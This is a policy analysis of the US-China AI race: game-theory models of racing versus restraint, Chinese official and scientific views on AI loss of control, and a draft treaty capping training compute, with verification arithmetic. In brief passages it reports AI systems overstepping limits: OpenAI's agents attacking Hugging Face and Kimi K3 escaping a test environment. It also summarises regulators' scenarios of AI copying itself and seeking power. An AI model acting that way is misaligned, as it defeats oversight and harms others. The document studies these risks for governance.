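The race argument usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Promises to hold back are unreliable, because each side would gain by breaking its own. A defender of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

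In an assurance game, each side does best by doing what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither side can do better by changing course alone. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma, and other writers call it a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other in steps, starting with scores that represent the race argument and changing one score for each part of their case. Their argument uses only the order of the scores, not their exact size. The table shows the scores for one of the two states.

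| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The danger of a race does not by itself remove the dilemma, because racing still scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). If dominance is doubtful, racing alone scores only as well as mutual restraint, but a state unsure of its rival would still race, since racing is never worse and sometimes better. The dilemma becomes an assurance game only when the score for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The result therefore depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that judging the likelihood of such cooperation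 is outside their paper's scope.

They could have made a stronger case by counting the risk that a state racing alone also loses control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each state values mutual restraint at 0, winning at 50, losing at −50, and a catastrophe, which would affect both states, at −200. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. A state that races alone then has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 50 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, for an average gain of 25. The table gives the other results, along with those for a more dangerous technology.

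| | Danger of 10% (one races) or 20% (both race) | Danger of 30% (one races) or 40% (both race) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 25 | −25 |
| Both race | −40 | −80 |
| It alone holds back | −65 | −95 |

At the lower danger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (25 rather than 0) or races (−40 rather than −65). At the higher danger, a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, because racing alone would leave it 25 worse off. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, since −80 is better than −95.

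So a government that believes superintelligence is dangerous may no longer be tempted to cheat, but still fear that the other side will. Convincing both governments of the danger would not be enough, because each would also need some assurance that the other was holding back. Verification is meant to provide that assurance. If the other side races, holding back is the better choice only when the danger exceeds 60 per cent with one side racing and 70 per cent with both.

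Katzke and Futerman argue that states could rely on verification that is far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. In their illustrative scores, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with those scores should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the example above, at the higher danger, a state would need to be about 38 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

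But how sure a state must be of its rival depends mainly on how much it would lose by racing alone. If the dangers were 21 and 31 per cent, mutual racing would still be a disaster, at −62, but a state would lose only 2.5 by racing alone. It would therefore need to be about 89 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Near the boundary between the two games, weak verification would not be enough.

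### How much would governments have to fear a catastrophe?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to find that boundary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the preprint with four possible situations described earlier, which has not been peer reviewed. In their model, each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses and wins faces no risk of catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Racing also makes winning more likely. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but in the paper's main case, a state that races while the other pauses has a chance of about 82 per cent.

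A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,L - 1$$

C is how bad losing control would be, relative to a safe win worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. s is the chance that the winner of a race keeps control, here 0.85. L is the state's chance of losing if both sides pause. B is the speed gained by racing, which shrinks as uncertainty about how to build superintelligence grows.

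Under the formula, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it expected the other to. Above that, each would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for racing from 1.6 to about 0.8, because a sprint is less likely to succeed. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent lowers it by about the same amount.

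A mutual pause is harder to reach when one state is ahead. If the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning after both paused, the follower would pause only if losing control were at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold is more than twice the one for equal states, because a state that expects to lose a careful race has more to gain from racing recklessly. The state that is behind, usually described as China, therefore needs the most convincing of the danger.

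The results depend on some assumptions that favour a pause. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk from surveys of AI researchers, but they acknowledge that the typical estimate for human extinction is nearer 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the boundary for equal states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. The model also assumes that a pause leads to perfectly safe superintelligence. A real pause might end with the safety problem unsolved, and would then be worth less. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a stable pause.

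Advocates argue that governments are moving towards a pause because fear of losing control is growing, and they point to open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Growing fear among researchers and voters also doesn't show that the people who would have to agree to a pause are becoming more afraid.

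Two RAND studies, written separately from the four papers, also suggest that the game can change. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is named after the less hopeful game. But Roussel and colleagues say its model bridges the two views, taking account of what states believe about the costs and about how soon AGI will arrive.

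### What if leaders don't share these beliefs?

The argument from self-interest works only on leaders who accept its estimate of the danger, and some clearly don't. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said of military AI that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making a system do what people intend). In the worked example, racing alone is the better choice until its risk of catastrophe passes 20 per cent, which is higher than many researchers would estimate. That threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 200, still a modest figure for human extinction, the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent.

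One government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. If one government believes the danger is at the lower level and the other believes it is at the higher, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will then do better by racing too. Advocates therefore have to persuade both the US and Chinese governments, and each government has to believe that the other is persuaded. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would be equally bad for both states and leave differing beliefs for later work.

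Leaders may also care more about who wins the race than the example assumes. *The Triple Risk* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as the end of humanity, it will build. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse that choice.

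In the more dangerous version of the worked game, a state that valued winning at more than about 86 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, and verification would do little to change its mind. A state that only feared losing, and rated losing as badly as a catastrophe, would still prefer mutual restraint. It would need to be 75 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, instead of 38 per cent, but verification could reassure it.

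A third group of leaders might accept that the danger is real and race because of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to spend extra time on safety, then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. The argument is serious because a careful leader far ahead of a careless follower might well be safer than two equals. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives it some support, since a leader well ahead will sometimes pause even while its rival races. But in the case of the 88 per cent favourite, pausing while the rival races cuts the leader's chance of winning to about 62 per cent.

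*The Triple Risk* argues that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accepts American terms or can be disarmed with tolerable losses. The plan also requires a US government that will use its lead to work on safety, and the paper finds little sign of that in the Trump administration. Nobody knows in advance how long the safety work will take, so a lead of a few months might be ample or useless.

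Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on the hardest case, whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic because one country's choice affects the other's, and they see little sign that a race to AGI has begun. Someone who believes that China will never stop can therefore accept most of their paper and still want to race.

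### A race with no finish line

Another argument is that the prize is smaller than it appears because any lead would be temporary. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but that AI has no such endpoint. If one country has better AI this year, a competitor will have similar AI soon afterwards. Arbel and Tokson think a country could win for good only by using its temporary lead to conquer its rival or permanently disable it, and that anyone who wants this should say so openly.

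Advocates expect leads to be short because knowledge spreads. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing the models themselves.

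If this is right, the leader's progress partly drives its rivals' progress, and by slowing down it would slow them too. But Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept a lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, because those depend on factories and practical skill that outsiders can't easily copy. They also see a possible exception in AI that improves itself, where a small lead might grow quickly. They doubt that the lead would last, since shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader down and rivals could start the same process. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such rapid self-improvement would make loss of control more likely, so there might be no human winner.

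A smaller prize could change the result of the worked example. If the catastrophe stays at −200 and the dangers at 10 and 20 per cent, but winning and losing are worth only 10 and −10, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of −11. If its rival races, it can expect −29 by holding back and −40 by racing too. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither side needs assurance that the other will hold back. But if the catastrophe shrinks in proportion, to −40, the original prisoner's dilemma returns on a smaller scale.

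Advocates who use this argument therefore have to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without giving anyone lasting dominance. That view is coherent, since an engineered plague could kill millions without making its inventor dominant, and a system that escaped control would serve no country. The view is harder to defend for superintelligence, and Arbel and Tokson themselves say that its strategic advantages could be enormous. In that case they return to the danger, and call building superintelligence before anyone can control it "a race toward a brick wall".

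The lack of a finish line also affects which limits make sense. If falling behind for a year does little lasting harm, a country can regulate its own AI companies without waiting for a treaty, as it does with medicines and cars. Arbel and Tokson mainly want this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, though they also mention pacing and international agreements. In their view, the race argument does not justify rejecting domestic safety rules, even if China never signs an agreement.

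But leaking knowledge also makes a long ban harder to maintain. As methods improve and spread, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors watching the largest data centres would miss. *The Triple Risk* predicts this in the long run, and is more optimistic about shared safety research than about restrictions on what AI can do. No country gains if its rival loses control, so each has a selfish reason to share its safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

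## What is known about whether China would accept limits?

The game-theory models require an assumption about what the Chinese government wants, which outsiders can only infer from its plans, spending and official writing. Advocates of limits usually claim that China is not racing to superintelligence and that its leaders also want to keep AI under control. Even if both claims are true, China could still refuse an agreement. Its government may object to foreign inspectors in its data centres, want to keep its options open, or think its own laws are enough to control AI.

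### What is China trying to build?

China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ initiative, aims to spread AI applications through the whole economy. Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost growth and ease the country's demographic problems, and it resembles Internet+, a 2015 plan that did much the same for the internet.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI). The magazine Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that the government has not settled on an approach. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches people at everything. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the magazine that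 the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) writes that Beijing judges leadership in AI by how widely public services and industries use it, while Washington looks at computing power, market value and benchmark scores. But Turbov adds that it would be naive to dismiss the competition between them.

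Investment figures point the same way. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This common comparison is crude because it leaves out companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which can fund AI from their other businesses. Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. This is better evidence, because such a project would be hard to hide. However, the American government has not centralised computing power either. If there is an American race to superintelligence, companies are running it, so the aims of Chinese companies matter as much as those of Chinese ministries.

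Those companies are more ambitious than the AI+ initiative. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the heads of Chinese laboratories also discuss recursive self-improvement in public. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist at Tencent described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to hold back this process. Zhipu also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, so the company evidently sees no conflict between red lines in general and a model that trains itself.

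The post describes Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, a Chinese company could come close to building superintelligence without having set out to win a race to it.

Some of China's restraint may also come from a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so it would make little sense for them to rely entirely on scale. Several prominent scientists have a different reason for not doing so. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua both think that true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. Cheaper chips would not change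 their view, but might lead a company to pursue scale if only a lack of chips or money had held it back.

### How seriously does the government take loss of control?

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before the incidents of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, loss of control first appeared as an explicit scenario in a September 2024 safety framework, written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later, the regulator's expanded version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this behavior. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the aim was to guard against threats to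 human survival.

Joint guidelines on AI agents followed in May 2026. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. These rules are stronger evidence of concern than speeches are, because Chinese companies have to bear the cost of following them. But they don't limit how fast a company can build more capable models.

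The strongest official warning so far came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. As jacquesthibs summarises it, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. (Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".) Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But the article contains no call to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Sheehan's remark is about the strength of the language and where it appeared, so it is not evidence that Beijing is ready to negotiate.

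Other official writing from 2026 combines serious warnings with a refusal to slow down. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the journal's website, explains Xi Jinping's wish that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. It says that stability without speed is stagnation and that speed without stability is reckless. Five days later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Zhong (2026) wrote on the same site, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the American habit of leaving AI to the market, but also criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers, and argued that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

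Two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a piece from the Party newspaper People's Daily, set out what a safe and controllable system would require. Zhang, who heads a regional academy of social sciences, asks for:

- risk management from a model's development to its retirement;
- close monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems;
- more research on safety evaluations and adversarial testing;
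- lists of forbidden practices that mark clear red lines;
- cooperation with other countries on testing and emergencies, provided that it protects China's security and development interests.

Several of these would fit into an international agreement on red lines. None of them would delay development beyond the time that testing takes.

### Control of AI, or control by the Party?

When advocates say that Chinese leaders also want control, they mean that humans should be able to stop or correct AI systems, but China's security officials often worry instead about threats to the regime. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one of them was a threat to the security of the political regime. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения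 интелект* (2026), relaying a Newsweek article, says that Chen put this risk first and feared that hostile forces would use foreign models to spread false and harmful messages. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with links to the Chinese intelligence services, gave similar advice in a November article in the Central Party School's newspaper, summarised in Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). Fu warned, much as Western advocates of pacing do, that technology was advancing faster than institutions. But his remedies were firmer Party leadership on national security, faster lawmaking, less dependence on foreign technology, and a national network that would use AI to detect threats.

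A government can pursue most of those remedies alone. It doesn't need a treaty to censor deepfakes or replace foreign chips, but it would need other countries' cooperation to protect itself from an uncontrolled system built abroad. So the warnings in the regulator's framework and in *Qiushi* give advocates' case some support, while Chen's fears could just as easily lead China to expand its AI industry.

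### What do Chinese scientists and students think?

Chinese scientists disagree about the danger, as Western ones do. Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. Zeng is prominent enough that People's Daily published a dialogue between him and one of its commentators in January 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

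Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, opposes slowing down. SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post, quotes him as telling a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that fears were no reason to restrict it. He said restrictions should apply only to systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals.

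Such statements aren't always detailed. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews what three scientists have said over the years, and finds them reasonable in recognising dangers but sometimes vague about the specifics. It would be hard to predict from these remarks how the scientists would advise a government considering a draft treaty.

Surveys give a rough idea of opinion among people who may later hold influential jobs. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, about half from each.

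| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will be safe without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | 12% |

The students wanted regulation and cooperation, but more of them opposed a pause than supported one. By contrast, about 60 per cent of Americans polled by YouGov in 2023 supported a pause. The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction. Yet when they were asked which risk from AI concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common answer, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

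Another Chinese survey, by a research centre that Zeng runs, suggests that support for a pause depends heavily on its scope. About 27 per cent of respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but only about 6 per cent supported one on all research into large models. About 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in public-facing services.

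The student survey has several limitations, most of which Corvino and Li acknowledge. Students at two elite universities do not represent the country. Respondents gave their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment, so they may have been careful about what they said, and the large majorities for regulation and for cooperation match the government's position. Such caution is less of a concern for the question about a pause, on which opinion was split. The survey is also more than two years old, so it cannot show how the students would have answered after the attack on Hugging Face.

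### The sceptical reading

A sceptic would say that official warnings are easy to issue. In September 2026, the blogger Noah Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China still had to become "properly scared". The *Qiushi* article appeared two months later and suggests that some people near the top are worried. But at the end of November, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, published in the state-run Global Times, mocked a New York Times writer for predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. It boasted that Chinese AI was advancing at a fast, steady pace while Americans argued about whether to slow down. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid with far less authority than *Qiushi*, so the two should not count equally. But anyone who takes *Qiushi* as a guide to official thinking has to accept the rest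 of what appears there, including the praise of speed.

China could also pursue both wide use of AI and leadership at the frontier. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in another Party journal, calls AI a production tool and warns against treating it as a kind of digital life. That supports the claim that China sees AI as an ordinary technology. But Yang also complains that China is too used to following others, and describes the move "from following to leading" as a key problem to solve. Di, who contrasts China's practical approach with America's quest for "the singularity", wants the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A government that took this advice would need competitive models to sell, and could reach the frontier for commercial reasons.

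The sceptic's best point is that China is behind, and a country that is behind has reason to favour limits that mainly restrain the leader. Much of the Chinese writing fits this. Chen's essay warned about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and Zhong addressed a call for caution to the world's leading AI companies, many of which are American. The model by Roussel and colleagues also implies that a follower must fear a catastrophe more than a country level with its rival would before it agrees to pause.

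The agent guidelines are some evidence against this reading, because they restrict Chinese companies and not American ones. Beijing also has reason to worry about Chinese models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Beijing's rejection of a slowdown in September is hard to interpret. If China cared only about its position relative to the United States, it should welcome a pause, since a fixed ceiling would let it catch up. But it was reacting to Amodei's proposal, which combined pacing with tighter export controls and which Global Times said had a "hidden agenda". A government could reject that package and still accept a limit that treated both countries alike.

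### How American rhetoric affects Chinese safety advocates

Samm Sacks heard a complaint in Shanghai that the opening line of Trump's Action Plan, which says the United States is racing for "global dominance", had hurt Chinese advocates of guardrails. The complaint is understandable, because anyone in Beijing who proposes a costly safety rule has to persuade officials who have read that line and can use the same race argument against the rule.

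Xiao, of Tsinghua University, describes the same problem in *Beyond the AI Race*. Talk of a race leads officials to see even precautions as strategic moves, and makes it politically difficult to cooperate without appearing to give up an advantage. Xiao therefore thinks calls for sweeping agreements may be unrealistic, and suggests exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises, shared terminology and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Since even a supporter of cooperation proposes such modest steps, an American negotiator who began by proposing a pause might find few allies in Beijing willing to defend it.

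Americans who work with Chinese scientists can also face political criticism for it. Transformer reports that conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" when he held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists.

It is uncertain how much harm the rhetoric has done. Official Chinese warnings about loss of control became stronger after the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, with the regulator's expanded framework that September and the *Qiushi* article the following year. So race talk has not silenced the people who give these warnings. American accidents may even have helped them, since Zhong's commentary was a direct response to the Hugging Face attack. But official writing still did not ask for a slowdown. That could be because race talk left people free to describe the danger but made it harder to propose restraint. It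 could also be because Chinese leaders simply want fast development, and the published evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has yet proposed a serious limit to the Chinese government and received an answer. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but this agreement doesn't commit either country to slow its AI development. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", but China's short record of their meeting adds little detail. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that same week that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

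Advocates can say with some confidence that the Chinese state shows no public sign of running a project to build superintelligence, and that it treats loss of control as a danger worth planning for. This evidence challenges any certainty that China will never stop, but it does not support the claim that China would agree to a pause or to pacing, which its official writers and at least one senior adviser reject.

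A narrow red line has better prospects. Gao argues against restrictions in general, but he makes an exception for systems that go beyond their design or change their own goals, which is close to a red line that Western advocates might propose. The line would be difficult to define. Zhipu could argue that its "fully self-training" model keeps the goals its developers gave it, and negotiators would have to decide whether to allow such a model.

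## How do advocates answer the charge that a rival would cheat?

Many opponents expect that China would cheat on any limit it signed. Advocates reply that, with verification, a limit would depend on whether others could catch a cheating rival in time, rather than on whether the rival is honest. They seldom argue that the Chinese government keeps its word. Convincing evidence that cheating would be caught in time would also give each government the confidence it needs in the other's restraint before it holds back itself.

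*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project, and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. By that standard, a verification system that only catches careless companies would be inadequate.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a detailed attempt to answer the charge that a rival would cheat. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and think superintelligence might have to wait decades. They released the draft in November 2025, and a conference on safe and ethical AI published a version in its proceedings in July 2026.

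### What the draft would limit

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Its main rules are compute thresholds, counted in arithmetical operations:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must show officials the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
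- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.

The ban starts at a level low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because they do not know how much computing power would produce a dangerous model and they expect training methods to improve.

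To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could still own their chips and use them to run existing models.

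The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might resume it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and think governments could track many of them.

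A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council could then demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. It would remain a legitimate target if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

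### How would inspectors find the chips and check what they do?

Satellites can find the largest data centres by their size, electrical substations and heat. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. Inspectors could visit any building that draws a suspicious amount of power, including aluminium smelters, to check for a hidden data centre. They could also compare the chips a country declares with the manufacturers' sales records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the plans of new data centres for hidden rooms, as inspectors do with nuclear plants.

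New chips are easier to track than old ones because, as Miotti pointed out, the most advanced ones depend on one Taiwanese and one Dutch company. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. But China is developing its own supply chain and would have to open its factories to inspectors too. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, Scher and colleagues propose that it declare itself bound by the treaty without joining it.

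Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether anyone is using them to train a new model or only to run an existing one. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slow cables between them would let a data centre serve its customers but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

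*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on lessons from arms control, describes chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used without revealing the details of the training. Scher and colleagues expect that a version good enough to resist a hostile government would take another two to five years to develop, plus time to install. Until then, they think the only reliable options are to keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

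Other researchers would phase out chips that can train frontier models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch to making chips that run approved models quickly but are no practical use for training new ones. As the old chips went out of service, inspectors would have less to watch.

### How easily could a country hide a violation?

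The draft's numbers make it possible to work this out. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit format. Suppose a developer uses the 8-bit format and gets half of the maximum speed, so that each chip contributes 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen chips would then perform

$$16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

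operations a second. They would reach 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

The table gives the times for larger groups of chips. The first two columns of times and the ratings for satellites come from Scher and colleagues. The column for 10²⁶ extends the same arithmetic to a hypothetical model that needs a hundred times the computing the ban allows. All the figures assume that the chips work together without losing speed, the developer wastes no time on experiments or failed attempts, and training methods stay as they are.

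| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to 10²² (needs approval) | Time to 10²⁴ (banned above this) | Time to 10²⁶ (100 times the ban) | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | None |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | None |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Some |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | High |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | High |

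A determined government could break the ban in secret. A thousand chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, draw about as much power as a thousand homes, and pass the threshold in 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site of that size, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

But a model that only just broke the ban would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so the cheat would not gain much from it. The same thousand chips would have to run undetected for more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand could do it in four months, but satellites would probably spot them. Mint similarly argues that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. The low threshold is meant to leave a wide gap between what is illegal and what is dangerous, so that inspectors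 have time to catch a cheat, but nobody knows how wide the gap is.

Better algorithms would make it easier to cheat at a hidden site. In recent years, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years, and a hidden site with a thousand chips could train it in about four months. After a little more than four years, the site would need 12 days. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, even though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

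A government could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 chips. It could then reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, and the other side would have spent the first five waiting for an explanation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving so many chips in place gives other countries little time to react. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. The hardwired pause would reduce this danger gradually, but would help little in the first years.

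### What do critics say, and which objections remain unanswered?

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes the popular objection that an agreement with China would be "unverifiable by its nature", because AI emits no gases that a satellite could detect and inspectors could not check companies in a vast authoritarian country. The point about gases overlooks heat and electricity use, which make the largest data centres conspicuous, but it is much more persuasive about small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that were underwater or otherwise hidden and had strict security.

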